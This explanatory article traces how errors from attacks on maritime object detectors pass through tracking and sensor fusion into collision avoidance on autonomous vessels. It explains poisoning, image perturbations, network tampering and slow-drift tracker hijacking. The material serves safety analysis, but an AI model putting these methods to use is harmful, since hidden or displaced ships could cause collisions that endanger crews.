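# How attacks on object detection can spread to collision avoidance in autonomous vessels

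## How an autonomous vessel detects and avoids other ships

An autonomous vessel is a ship or boat whose software does some or all of the navigation, with or without a remote operator. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. To avoid other traffic, the software has to find nearby craft, estimate where they are going, work out which of them it might hit, and change course or speed in time. Separate software modules do these jobs in sequence, each using the output of the one before. The collision-avoidance module determines when to turn, usually from a list of nearby ships with their positions and velocities rather than directly from camera images or radar echoes. If the list is wrong, the module can steer the vessel into danger even when its calculations are correct.

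*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) notes that vessels with such software already operate in harbours and at sea. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists uses for craft that need little or no human intervention, including environmental monitoring, hydrologic surveys, search and rescue, military reconnaissance and defence. Merchant ships entered the field through trials, several of which governments reported to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, around 2020 and 2021. These included trials of a Japanese car carrier and of an 80-metre French ship, based in Toulon, that people steered from a school near Paris. In 2026 the term "autonomous vessel" still covers everything from a small survey boat with nobody aboard to a large ship whose crew can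 take over from the software at any moment.

### An encounter between two ships

Own ship, the vessel under study, heads north at 6 m/s, or about 12 knots. A target ship, another vessel that own ship must avoid, is 2,400 m east and 2,400 m north of own ship and heads west at the same speed. Both run on engines and the weather is clear. After 400 seconds, own ship has moved 2,400 m north and the target ship 2,400 m west, so they reach the same point.

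The two ships start √(2,400² + 2,400²) ≈ 3,394 m apart. Relative to own ship, the target moves 6 m/s west and 6 m/s south, so the gap closes at √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 m/s. The eastward and northward distances shrink at the same rate, so the target stays at a bearing of 45° throughout the approach. From the bridge, it would appear to stay in the same place off the starboard (right-hand) bow and slowly grow larger.

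Own ship has to give way. If it immediately turned 45° to starboard and kept its speed, it would pass behind the target, coming no closer than about 1,300 m (ignoring the time the turn takes).

### From the sensors to the rudder

An interface is the point where one module passes data to the next. When everything works, the encounter produces roughly the following data, with an illustrative confidence score.

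| Interface | What crosses it | In the encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors to object detection | Camera and radar images | A small hull shape and an echo, 45° to starboard |
| Object detection to tracking and fusion | Type, position and confidence score of each object | "Power-driven vessel", 45° to starboard, 0.9 |
| Tracking and fusion to risk assessment | Tracks: position and velocity of each ship | 2,400 m east, 2,400 m north, moving west at 6 m/s |
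| Risk assessment to route planning | Dangerous tracks and the rule that applies | Collision in 400 s; crossing; own ship gives way |
| Route planning to steering | Course and speed | Steer 045° at 6 m/s |
| Steering to machinery | Rudder angle or thruster commands | Turn to starboard |

Every sensor has limitations. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, a visible-light camera gives detailed images at medium range, but haze, rain, snow, darkness and glare degrade them. X-band radar has an angular resolution of 0.5° to 1°. At 3,394 m, that is 30 to 59 m, so two boats side by side at that range can merge into one echo. S-band radar works better in bad weather but has lower resolution. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is accurate to about 2 cm, but only at short to medium range. The Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position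 and speed by radio, has a long range and a resolution of about 10 m, but it updates slowly, and a crew can switch it off or transmit false data.

Object detection finds and classifies the objects in one camera or radar image and gives each a position and a confidence score. Camera systems often use the YOLO family of neural networks. Christensen and colleagues describe these networks as fast enough for real-time use but limited to a narrow set of object types and unreliable on scenes unlike their training data. Distance also makes detection harder, since a target ship 50 m long would be about 19 pixels wide at the start of the encounter in an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° field of view.

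A single detection contains no history, so the tracking software links detections over time into a track, an estimate of an object's position and velocity. Sensor fusion combines the camera, radar and AIS data into one picture of the surroundings. To do this, it has to determine whether a shape in the image, a radar echo and an AIS message belong to the same ship. The images are usually not passed on after this step, so later modules cannot recover what was in them.

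What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on which sensors feed the tracks. According to Christensen and colleagues, the collision-avoidance module in deployed systems typically receives tracks from AIS and radar. On such a vessel, fooling the camera detector would not change the course unless the camera's detections also entered the tracks.

The collision-avoidance module assesses risk and plans the route. It extends each track into the future to find the distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) and the time until the ships reach it (TCPA), in this example 0 m and 400 seconds. One common planning method, scenario-based model predictive control, then simulates a finite set of course and speed changes. It gives each a penalty that combines collision risk, breaches of the traffic rules and the effort of the manoeuvre, and picks the one with the lowest penalty. Christensen and colleagues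 stress that this method and its main alternatives work on geometry and rules and do not interpret the scene. The simulation represents the target ship only by its track. A ship without a track therefore adds no collision risk to any option, and the planner holds course because that takes no effort.

The steering system turns the chosen course into commands for the machinery. The research vessel of Christensen and colleagues follows waypoints using azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel to push in any direction. The steering system uses measurements of the vessel's position and heading to correct any drift from the ordered course, but it cannot detect from them that the ordered course was a mistake.

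### The rules for avoiding collisions

The planner's standard for a correct manoeuvre comes from the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, which date from a 1972 IMO convention. The U.S. Coast Guard's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules* contains their text. The rules apply to every vessel on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can use, whether a person or a computer is steering.

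Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and every other suitable means, good enough to fully appraise the risk of collision. The wording is awkward for a ship with nobody aboard, where sensors and object detection have to do the lookout's work. An attack on them leaves the vessel without a proper lookout even though every device is switched on.

Under Rule 7 of *COLREG* (2026), a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel "does not appreciably change", as in the example. The rule also forbids assumptions based on scanty information and requires a vessel to assume that a risk exists if there is any doubt. This sensible precaution only helps if the software passes its uncertainty along. If a false track arrives with a high confidence score, or a ship is missing from the list, the collision-avoidance module receives no sign of uncertainty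 that would trigger the precaution.

Once a risk exists, the duties depend on how the two vessels approach each other:

- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** A vessel overtakes when it comes up on another from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam, the line straight out from her side. The overtaking vessel keeps clear until it is finally past.
- **Head-on (Rule 14).** Two power-driven vessels that meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side.
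- **Crossing (Rule 15).** When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its own starboard side keeps out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoids passing ahead.

The example is a crossing. Own ship has the target to starboard and must give way.

The boundaries between these situations are sharp, but the vessel can only estimate the quantities that determine which one applies. Suppose own ship approaches another vessel from her starboard side, 25° behind her beam. Own ship is overtaking and has to keep clear. At 20° it would be crossing, with the other vessel to port, and would have the right to hold its course. An error of five degrees in the other ship's estimated heading can therefore reverse the duty. Rule 13 requires human navigators to assume that they are overtaking when in doubt. Again, this protects an autonomous vessel only if the uncertainty in its estimates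 is passed on to the system that makes the decision.

Under Rules 16 and 17, the give-way vessel must take early and substantial action, while the stand-on vessel keeps its course and speed so that the other can predict its movements. The stand-on vessel may act as soon as the give-way vessel is clearly failing to, and it must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. So if own ship is the give-way vessel and fails to turn, the target ship's crew may still prevent a collision. But because they must first keep their course and speed, they start late and have less room to manoeuvre. They should also avoid turning to port, towards own ship, if they can.

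Rule 18 sets priorities by vessel type. A power-driven vessel underway generally keeps out of the way of a vessel that cannot manoeuvre properly, one whose work restricts her movement, one engaged in fishing, and a sailing vessel. The object detector's classification therefore affects which vessel is legally required to give way. In the example, a wrong label would change little, because own ship gives way in any case. But if the target were a sailing boat on the port side, software that labelled her "power-driven" would hold its course when it should give way.

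Rules 13 to 18 apply only while the vessels are in sight of one another. In fog, Rule 19 applies instead, and neither ship has the right to hold its course and speed. A vessel that has detected another by radar alone must determine whether there is a danger of collision and, if so, take avoiding action in ample time.

### Errors, faults and failures

Reliability engineers define "error", "failure" and "fault" precisely, but not always in the same way. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) follows a textbook by Marvin Rausand, which defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one, a failure as the event in which an item stops being able to do what it should, and a fault as the state in which it cannot. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes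 a chain in which an active fault produces an error, the error propagates and becomes a failure, and the failure causes a fault in the next system.

Laprie's sequence of fault, error and failure suits a vessel built from modules. Suppose the object detector has learned too little about pale hulls in low sun. That weakness is a fault, and it may lie dormant for years. When a pale ship appears in low sun, the detector's output omits it, which is an error. Object detection fails when that output reaches the tracking software. The defective input is then a fault in the tracking software, which produces no track for the ship.

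This is a cascading failure. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, the road-vehicle safety standard of that name defines a cascading failure as the failure of one element that causes other elements of the same item to fail. The standard distinguishes this from a common-cause failure, in which a single event or root cause makes two or more elements fail, as when fog blinds both the camera and the lidar.

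The definition of failure in ISO 26262, the car safety standard, fits ships imperfectly. As quoted in Haworth's *A question about ISO26262* (2017), it requires that an element lose the ability to perform a function. A collision-avoidance module that holds course because it has no track of another ship has not lost that ability, since it would turn if given a correct track. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, gives a broader definition that is more useful here. A system fails when the service it delivers deviates from correct service, even if it meets a specification that described the job badly. By this definition the module has failed, because its job was to keep the ship clear of others. A cascading failure on an autonomous vessel is then one in which a module's error makes later modules fail although they work as designed. Sitorus and colleagues conclude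 that tests of single components are limited evidence about the whole system, because failures can arise from interactions between subsystems that each function correctly.

These definitions apply whatever caused the first fault, but the cause greatly affects the risk. Faults caused by sun, fog or worn connectors occur at harmless moments as well as dangerous ones, and engineers can estimate how often. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input or training data that makes the model err, and the attacker can choose the error for its effect on the ship. Losing a target for two seconds at a range of 3 km does no harm, but an attacker would want to hide the same ship for the last three minutes of the approach, or shift its track just enough that the crossing looks safe. A detector's miss rate on ordinary test images helps engineers estimate accidental failures in similar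 conditions, but it is a poor guide to how the detector will perform against an attacker looking for the worst case.

### The remote operator

If a crewless vessel makes such an error, the last chance to catch it is at a remote operation centre ashore. Christensen and colleagues describe centres where a person continuously monitors the vessel and intervenes when necessary. Most centres assign one operator to each vessel. The industry hopes to have one person or a small team supervise many vessels, but in a controlled study that Christensen and colleagues cite, operators performed worse with three vessels than with one. Their performance also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

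The ships also keep closing while an operator takes control. Christensen and colleagues report that first experiments on highly automated inland vessels suggest takeover times above 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios, and surveys about conventional merchant ships suggest minutes. In the example encounter, the ships close by 170 m in 20 seconds and by about 1,500 m in three minutes, which is nearly half their starting distance. Both times are counted from when the operator knows that something is wrong. An operator watching a single camera feed may well spot a ship that the detector missed, but one responsible for several vessels will depend more on alarms. Software that has no track of the target ship has no basis for raising an alarm.

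## How object detection at sea is attacked and where it fails

An object detector may miss a ship because of fog or distance, or because somebody has tampered with the image, the training data or the autonomous vessel's network. Either way, the tracking software receives the same list of detected objects, with that ship missing.

### From an image to boxes and scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers. The detector runs it through a neural network whose early layers respond to edges and textures and whose later layers respond to larger shapes, such as a hull or a mast. The output is a list of rectangular boxes. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf describe this output for YOLOv3, an older YOLO model, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. Each box has coordinates, a class probability and an objectness score, which estimates from 0 to 1 how likely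 the box is to contain any object. Multiplying the objectness score by the class probability gives a confidence score. If both are 0.95, the confidence is about 0.9, the same as for the target ship in the example encounter.

The network proposes far more boxes than there are objects. The software discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold, then removes boxes that overlap another so much that they probably show the same object. If the threshold is 0.5, the software keeps a ship that scores 0.9 but drops one that scores 0.45, which the tracking software then cannot distinguish from empty sea. To hide a ship, an attacker therefore only has to push its score below the threshold. A lower threshold would keep more weak detections of real ships, but it would also let through more waves and reflections.

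Single-stage detectors, which include the YOLO family, predict all boxes and classes in one pass. Two-stage detectors first pick out promising regions and then refine them. *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026) recommends single-stage detectors for onboard use because they are fast and need less computing power, but warns that they may lose more accuracy than two-stage detectors in severe haze because they have no refinement step.

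Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision, or mAP. Average precision combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of real objects that the detector finds, and mAP is its mean over all classes. In the common variant mAP50, a box counts as correct if it has the right class and the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The score therefore ignores moderate errors of position. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of its width and still count as correct, because the two boxes share 2/3 of a box's area and together cover 4/3. A fall in mAP50 also does not show whether the detector missed ships, reported ships that were not there or mislabelled them.

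### Small ships, glare, spray and fog

Neural networks shrink an image as they process it. At the start of the example encounter, the target ship is about 19 pixels wide. After a network has reduced the image's width by a factor of 32, the ship covers less than one cell of the resulting grid. Liu and colleagues warn that this shrinking can weaken or remove information about small objects. The network's early layers still hold the detail, but ripples, bright reflections, rain and clutter along the shore easily disturb them. A 5 m kayak seen from the side at the same distance would be less than 3 pixels wide even before the network shrinks the image.

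Water makes some common camera problems worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking* that it intensifies glare by reflecting sunlight, and that spray leaves drops on the lens or the bridge windows. Each drop bends the light and blurs or darkens part of the picture. Drops can stay in place for many images in a row, so the detector may keep missing objects in the same patch of sea. Fog lowers the contrast between a hull and the background, and it often comes with rain.

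According to Liu and colleagues, these conditions cause missed detections, false alarms and unstable positions, and detectors can confuse vessels with waves, wakes and shore structures. Confidence scores also become unreliable, so a low score no longer dependably indicates the doubt that should trigger the precaution in the COLREGs.

Other sensors do not fully make up for these weaknesses. Wang and colleagues note that private yachts and fishing boats may carry no AIS, and that radar can have difficulty detecting objects that reflect little of its signal. The camera may therefore be the only sensor that could detect some small craft, even though small craft are the hardest objects for it to detect.

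### Five kinds of error

According to Van Lier and colleagues, an attack can make objects vanish from a detector's output, fabricate them, misplace them or mislabel them. Accidental errors take the same forms. In a real-time system, slow output can be a fifth type of failure.

| Error | What the tracking software receives | Example at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Missed target | No box for a real object | A pale hull in fog scores below the threshold |
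| False target | A box where there is no object | A reflection passes for a small boat |
| Wrong class | A box in the right place with the wrong label | A sailing boat appears as "power-driven vessel" |
| Wrong position or size | A box that is displaced, too large or too small | The box includes the hull's reflection in the water |
| Late output | A correct box that arrives after the ship has moved | The computer falls behind the camera |

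These types describe the errors that pass from the detector to the tracking software, whatever their cause. A single event can produce more than one type. For example, if a bounding box shifts so far that it no longer overlaps the real ship, the result is a missed target at the ship's position and a false target at the box's new position.

The effect of a misplaced bounding box depends on what the software calculates from it. A shift of a few pixels changes the estimated direction very little, since 32 pixels span one degree in the example image. Distance is much harder to estimate from a single camera. One method calculates it from how far the ship's waterline lies below the horizontal. With a camera 15 m above the water and a ship 3,394 m away, moving the bottom edge of the box by one pixel changes the estimated distance by roughly 400 m. On a vessel that relies on this method, an attacker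 could therefore cause a large distance error by shifting the box only slightly.

Late output does less harm in open water than in a harbour. The target ship in the example moves at 6 m/s, so a box that arrives two seconds late is 12 m off, which hardly matters at a range of 3 km. For a fast boat doing 15 m/s at a range of 100 m, the same delay puts the box 30 m off. Liu and colleagues note that shipboard computers usually have limited computing power and many detectors need a lot of it, so a heavy detector can fall behind even without an attack.

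### How an attacker can reach the detector

An attacker needs some knowledge of the detector and some way of affecting it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's full design and internal values. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Van Lier and colleagues describe black-box attacks as harder and usually less effective. To affect the detector, the attacker must get something in front of the camera, into the data or onto the network.

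| Route | Access the attacker needs | Errors it tends to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned object in view | A surface that the camera can see, with no entry to the ship's systems | Missed target or wrong class, mostly for the marked object |
| Altered images | The camera, its data stream or the software that handles the images | Missed target, false target, wrong class, wrong position or size |
| Poisoned training data | The images that developers use to train the detector | Wrong class or missed target for chosen kinds of object |
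| Ship's network | A foothold on the network that carries images, detections or tracks | Any of the five, including late output |

**A patterned object** is the easiest route for an attacker because it needs no break-in. However, Van Lier and colleagues note that people can often see such patterns clearly. Distance also limits the attack at sea. In the example image, one pixel covers almost 2 m of a ship at 3,394 m, so the camera cannot resolve finer details of a pattern. At 500 m, a pixel covers about 27 cm, but the ships are only a minute from collision and the detector has already had more than five minutes to find the target. This route is therefore more worrying for encounters that begin at short range, as in harbours.

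**Altered images** avoid the problem of distance because the attacker changes the picture after the camera has taken it. Van Lier and colleagues tested such an attack on stored video of nine military and civilian land vehicles, filmed from 1,000 to 4,500 m away. They knew everything about the detector and added a faint pattern to every image so that it would miss the vehicles. A pattern prepared using vehicles at one distance reduced the median mAP by more than 95% at the other distances, and a pattern prepared using two of the vehicles had the same effect on the other seven.

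If that result holds for ships, an attacker would not need to know which vessel will appear or how far away it will be. But the experiment used land vehicles, and the attackers had designed the pattern for that detector, which Van Lier and colleagues call a worst case.

According to van Lier and colleagues, an attacker needs the full model only to prepare the attack, and might get it through an insider, theft or captured hardware, or because the developers used an open-source model. To use the finished pattern, the attacker only needs to reach the detector's input, for example through a software update, a compromised supplier or a maintenance visit. They think success is unlikely against military systems with several layers of security. That judgement may not apply to commercial vessels with weaker protection.

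**Poisoned training data** corrupts the detector before the vessel leaves port. The attacker adds altered images to the training set, and the detector learns incorrect patterns from them. In clean-label poisoning, the labels remain correct and the images change too subtly for a person to notice, so checking the labels won't reveal the attack. The attacker never has to approach a ship, and every vessel that uses the detector has the same fault. A second camera aboard gives little protection if it uses the same detector, because both can fail for the same reason.

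An attacker with **access to the ship's network** may not need to fool the neural network. If they can change the data sent between modules, they could delete a detection, add a false target or delay a message until it is out of date. The detector would still work normally, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem. How much the attacker can do depends on how the ship's network is laid out and whether the modules check where their data comes from.

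### Tests on degraded images

Wang and colleagues measured how poor images affect real-time detectors that are not under attack. They used software to degrade test images from three public collections in 25 ways, each at five levels of severity. Fifteen of these came from ImageNet-C, an established test for image classifiers. The ten they added include rain, drops on the lens, sun glare, objects blocking the view and mixtures such as rain with fog.

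The three sets contain 22,900 degraded images in total. Most of the original images did not come from a vessel's own camera. The largest set, SeaShips, comes from cameras on shore, as do 40 of the 51 videos that Wang and colleagues used from the Singapore Maritime Dataset. The smallest, from Belgian waterways, combines views from a barge and a drone.

Wang and colleagues tested several sizes of the YOLOv8, SSD, NanoDet-Plus and RT-DETR detectors. When they altered the contrast of the SeaShips images, the mAP50 of YOLOv8n, a small version of YOLOv8, fell by 43.0%. When they also added raindrops, the fall was 59.5%. A vessel operator who tested each condition separately would therefore underestimate the effect of ordinary bad weather, in which several occur together.

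Larger versions such as YOLOv8x held up better, but they need more computing power. On a small vessel, using one to reduce missed targets may therefore risk late detections.

All of these tests used stored images with artificial weather. The sun glare is centred on the upper edge of the ship's box, so every glare image has the sun almost directly behind a ship. These images are useful as a stress test but don't represent normal sailing. Wang and colleagues argue that artificial tests are still informative, citing other studies in which improvements on such tests carried over to real changes in conditions. This supports using the benchmark to choose between detectors, but it is much weaker evidence that a detector would lose exactly 43% on a dull day at sea.

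The benchmark also cannot establish how a detector would perform against an attacker, because Wang and colleagues studied natural degradation only.

### The poisoning study

Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*, tested clean-label poisoning on YOLOv5 by retraining it on a mix of clean and poisoned images based on an improved version of the Singapore Maritime Dataset. This experiment also used only stored images, without a vessel.

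The poisoning mainly caused the detector to assign the wrong class. Ingle and colleagues report that it classified 36.1% of rafts as boats. Its accuracy on rafts fell from 88.6% to 64.3%, while its accuracy on kayaks fell only from 80.1% to 78.8%. Accuracy barely changed for ferries and rose slightly for boats. The average across these four classes fell by only about six percentage points, so a developer who checked only the average could overlook the large drop for rafts.

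In one pair of similar pictures, the detector correctly labelled the raft in one picture with 0.82 confidence and labelled the raft in the other as a boat with 0.91 confidence. Raising the confidence threshold would have removed the correct label before the wrong one.

The study's reporting is inconsistent. Ingle and colleagues do not list "raft" among their dataset's seven classes. They give the clean detector's accuracy on boats as 94.2% in one table and 98.4% in another, and the figures for kayaks and ferries also disagree. In the main result, the 36.1% of rafts misread as boats and the 64.3% classified correctly add up to more than 100%. The study is a reason to take poisoning seriously as a threat to maritime detectors, but its error rates are too unreliable to estimate the risk to a particular vessel.

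### Plymouth's tests with real vessels

In a study from the University of Plymouth in England, *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and colleagues (2023) were concerned that researchers had mostly evaluated adversarial attacks in laboratories. They developed a set of adversarial test cases for the marine environment and used the university's fleet of autonomous vessels to collect real-world data.

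They report that several attacks can work against real maritime autonomous systems, with consequences of varying severity. The effects differed from those in the laboratory because conditions at sea are more changeable and complex. Laboratory tests alone therefore cannot establish whether a moving vessel is vulnerable to an attack.

Walter and colleagues describe their evaluation as "in situ", meaning where the systems operate. Their abstract does not specify whether they attacked a detector while it was running aboard or applied the attacks to footage from the fleet afterwards. This matters for collision avoidance because footage from real vessels captures real waves, light and camera movement, but only a live test can show whether a detection error affects the vessel's steering. The abstract reports neither success rates nor changes of course, so it supports a claim that maritime AI is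 vulnerable, but not a claim about collisions.

SeXTANT (Secure x Trustworthy AI Navigation) builds on SAIMAS, an earlier project about the security of AI on autonomous sea drones. It brings together the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI; Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity; and the University of Plymouth. In *Securing our oceans*, Tam shows a manipulated image that made the system classify a warship as a person. She also reports that researchers could make a model trained to recognise a submarine mistake it for something unrelated.

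Both examples are wrong-class errors. They could affect navigation if the software that uses the detections treats a person in the water differently from a ship, for instance by assuming the person will not move. Tam reports that systems that relied on one data source, such as a camera, were especially vulnerable, and that combining cameras with radar and other sensors reduced errors and the risk from attacks. Her short overview gives no test design or error rates, so it does not show how large that benefit is or whether it remains when several sensors are attacked at once.

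### The intrusion on the VL Prosperity

An attacker must get into a ship's network before attacking through it, and a case from 2026 suggests that outsiders can. On 21 August, Coast Guard personnel and FBI agents boarded the VL Prosperity, a supertanker about 333 m long, as it crossed the Gulf of Mexico on its way from Egypt to Galveston, Texas. *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’* (Greig, 2026) quotes the Coast Guard as saying there were signs that foreign attackers had compromised the ship's network. The ship was crewed, and no report describes it as autonomous.

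The team stayed aboard for four days. Rear Admiral Amy Grable, who leads the Coast Guard's cyber command, confirmed in an interview for CBS News' *Coast Guard and FBI boarded 2 energy tankers due to cyberattacks* that investigators had found malicious activity, but stressed that they had found no evidence that the ship had become unsafe to navigate. The ship's manager confirmed the inspection and said the vessel had been cleared for normal operations, according to Mint's *US eyes Iran as possible culprit in dozens of new cyberattacks* (2026).

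It is less certain how far the intruders got. Iranian state media claimed that hackers had reached the propulsion, navigation and cargo systems and cut the ship's communications for 30 hours. A former Coast Guard cyber official told CBS News that this account was unverified and that hackers linked to Iran often exaggerate their influence. In October, unnamed US officials partly supported the propulsion claim, saying that investigators had found evidence of temporary access to that system (Bloomberg, *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker*, 2026). It was still unclear how long the access had lasted or what the intruders could have controlled. The FBI repeated an earlier statement that there were no reports of disrupted operations or danger to the crew.

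By late November, the investigation covered up to 50 commercial ships. NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties* (2026) cites a US official who said attackers had moved from ships' office computers to the networks that control physical equipment. The official said they could have affected propulsion, steering and navigation but gave no example of this happening.

None of these reports describes anyone altering camera images, creating false radar targets or otherwise interfering with object detection on the VL Prosperity. The case is evidence only that attackers can reach shipboard networks, which is a precondition for some attacks on a detector.

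The effect of such access on an autonomous vessel depends on which systems share the network. Rob Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, told CBS News that a ship may have only one firewall between its internet connection and a single network that carries navigation, propulsion and steering. If images or detections travel over the same network, an intruder might reach them too.

Svante Einarsson, head of cyber security at the ship advisory firm DNV, told Bloomberg that most vessels have other systems that let the crew carry on after an attack. With nobody aboard, the software or a remote operator would have to switch to those systems. A remote operator would need a working connection to do this, and NPR's source described an extended communications blackout on at least one of the affected ships.

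## How detection errors pass through tracking and sensor fusion

The tracking software turns the detector's boxes into tracks, and in doing so it can remove an error or make it worse. If the detector misses a ship in a single image, the track normally continues undisturbed. But if the detector places the ship slightly further to one side in every new image, each detection looks plausible, and the track gains a sideways motion that the ship does not have.

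### Predict, match, update

For each target, a typical tracker stores four numbers: position east and north, and velocity east and north. Together they form the state, x. A matrix, P, records how uncertain the four numbers are and how their errors are related. When a new image or radar scan arrives, the tracker first predicts where the target should be by then. The most common method is the Kalman filter, which has two prediction equations:

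x⁻ = Fx

P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q

F moves the position forward by the velocity times the elapsed time and leaves the velocity unchanged. Q adds uncertainty because the ship may have turned or changed speed. The raised minus sign marks values that do not yet include the new detection.

The tracker then matches detections to tracks. It compares each detected position, z, with the predicted position, Hx⁻, where H picks the position out of the state. The combined uncertainty of the two is S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R, where R is the uncertainty of the detection. A detection can match the track only if it lies inside a gate around the prediction:

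(z − Hx⁻)ᵀS⁻¹(z − Hx⁻) ≤ γ

With two position coordinates, γ = 5.99 admits 95% of the target's real detections if the assumed uncertainties are right. In *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup*, Larsen and Mathiassen (2026) used a 95% gate in one of the trackers they tested on recordings from an uncrewed Norwegian vessel. If several detections fall inside the gate, some trackers choose the pairing of detections with tracks that fits best overall. Others use all the detections and weight each by the probability that it belongs to the track.

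Finally, the tracker updates the state:

K = P⁻HᵀS⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K(z − Hx⁻)

P = (I − KH)P⁻

I is the identity matrix, and the gain K determines how far the detection moves the estimate. Suppose the predicted position is uncertain by 15 m in each direction (one standard deviation) and the detection by 20 m. The combined uncertainty is √(15² + 20²) = 25 m, and the gate is a circle with a radius of about 61 m. A detection 70 m from the prediction falls outside the gate and has no effect on the track. A detection 50 m to the east falls inside. The gain for position is 15²/25² = 0.36, so the filter moves the estimate 18 m east.

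The same detection also changes the estimated velocity, because a ship that is further east than predicted has probably been moving east faster than estimated. If the covariance between the position and velocity errors is 25 m²/s, the gain for velocity is 25/625 = 0.04 per second. The 50 m difference changes the estimated velocity by 2 m/s, a third of the target ship's speed in the example encounter.

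### Confirming and deleting tracks

Waves and reflections produce false boxes, so trackers usually wait for several detections before they confirm a track and pass it on. One common type of rule requires, for instance, 3 detections in 5 frames. If the detector finds the target in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the chance of confirmation in one window of five frames is:

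10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A ship that the detector finds in 90% of frames passes the rule 99.1% of the time, but one that it finds in 30% of frames passes only 16.3% of the time. The rule is meant to filter out false boxes, and one that recurs in the same place in 5% of frames passes only about 0.1% of the time.

Over ten separate five-frame windows, the ship with a 30% chance of detection per frame has a 1 − 0.837¹⁰, or about 83%, chance of being confirmed. The harm may therefore be a delay rather than a permanent miss, and the length of the delay depends on the sensor. Ten windows take 5 seconds with a camera that delivers ten frames a second. *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles* (Eriksen and Breivik, 2019) describes full-scale sea trials in which the radar delivered a scan every 2.5 seconds. At that rate, ten windows would take 125 seconds, during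 which the ships in the example encounter would get about 1,060 m closer. Trackers that check the last five frames after every new frame would confirm the ship somewhat sooner.

In Eriksen and Breivik's trials, detection and tracking accounted for most of the delay, while the collision-avoidance calculation took only about 0.4 seconds. Larsen and Mathiassen set their radar's detection probability at 0.4 per scan, a design value rather than a measured rate. If that value is accurate, their radar, at 0.8 scans a second, would take about nine seconds on average to collect three detections. That delay would matter much more in a harbour than in open water.

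All of these figures assume that frames are independent, but a drop on the lens can stay for many images, and an attacker with access to the image stream can alter every one. Suppose the detector again finds ships in 30% of frames on average, but it finds the ship in every frame of 30% of encounters and in no frame of the other 70%. The chance of confirmation then stays at 30% no matter how many windows pass, and in most encounters the ship never gets a track. Correlation can also help false targets get confirmed. A false box that appears in only 5% of frames will pass the rule if three of those frames are consecutive.

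Deletion works similarly. When the detector misses a ship that already has a track, the tracker keeps predicting the ship's position and deletes the track only after a set number of misses. Until then, the predicted position grows less certain and the gate widens. With a velocity uncertainty of 2 m/s, the 61 m gate above would reach about 96 m after ten seconds without a detection, before the filter allows for manoeuvres. A wider gate makes it easier to find the ship again, but the tracker is also more likely to match the track to a wave or a neighbouring boat by mistake.

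Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, examined what these rules mean for an attack on a car. They cite a recommended setting for a camera with 30 frames a second, which starts a track after 6 frames with a detection and deletes it after 60 frames without one. An attacker would have to hide an object in about 60 frames in a row to be sure of erasing it from the tracks. They put the necessary success rate at over 98%, which no attack known to them had reached. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) also concludes that only attacks that succeed over several frames get past Kalman tracking in a car.

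This protection is weaker against an attacker who can alter every image after the camera takes it, as van Lier and colleagues did with stored video.

### From position error to velocity error

A Kalman filter averages out errors that scatter randomly around the true position, but not errors that all point the same way. If every detection is 60 m too far east, the track settles 60 m east of the ship, with the correct velocity. If the error grows, the velocity becomes wrong as well. For example, an eastward error that grows by 60 m in a minute adds about 1 m/s to the estimated eastward velocity.

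In the example encounter, the target ship moves west at 6 m/s, but with this drift its track would show 5 m/s. Over the 400 seconds until the ships meet, the velocity error alone would put the target's predicted position 400 m from its actual position.

The gate gives little protection against such a drift. At one radar scan every 2.5 seconds, the error grows by only 2.5 m between detections, far less than the gate's 61 m radius. As the tracker adjusts its velocity estimate, its predictions follow the false positions, and the differences between them shrink further. A tracker can reject a sudden jump of 100 m more easily than a slow drift of the same size.

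A camera that estimates distance from a ship's waterline is especially vulnerable. If the bottom edge of the bounding box drifts by one pixel over a minute at the start of the encounter, the estimated distance changes by roughly 400 m, which adds a false 6.7 m/s along the line of sight. A well-designed filter uses a large measurement noise covariance, R, for distances from a single camera. This makes the gain small and slows the effect, but does not remove it if the edge keeps moving in the same direction.

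Jia and colleagues used the link between position and velocity in an attack they call tracker hijacking. The attack makes the detector report a car slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker matches the displaced box to the car's existing track and gives that track a false sideways velocity. When the attack stops and the correct boxes return, the track's predicted position is too far away to match them. The false track can last up to 60 frames, or two seconds, while the real car has no track until the detector has found it in six frames.

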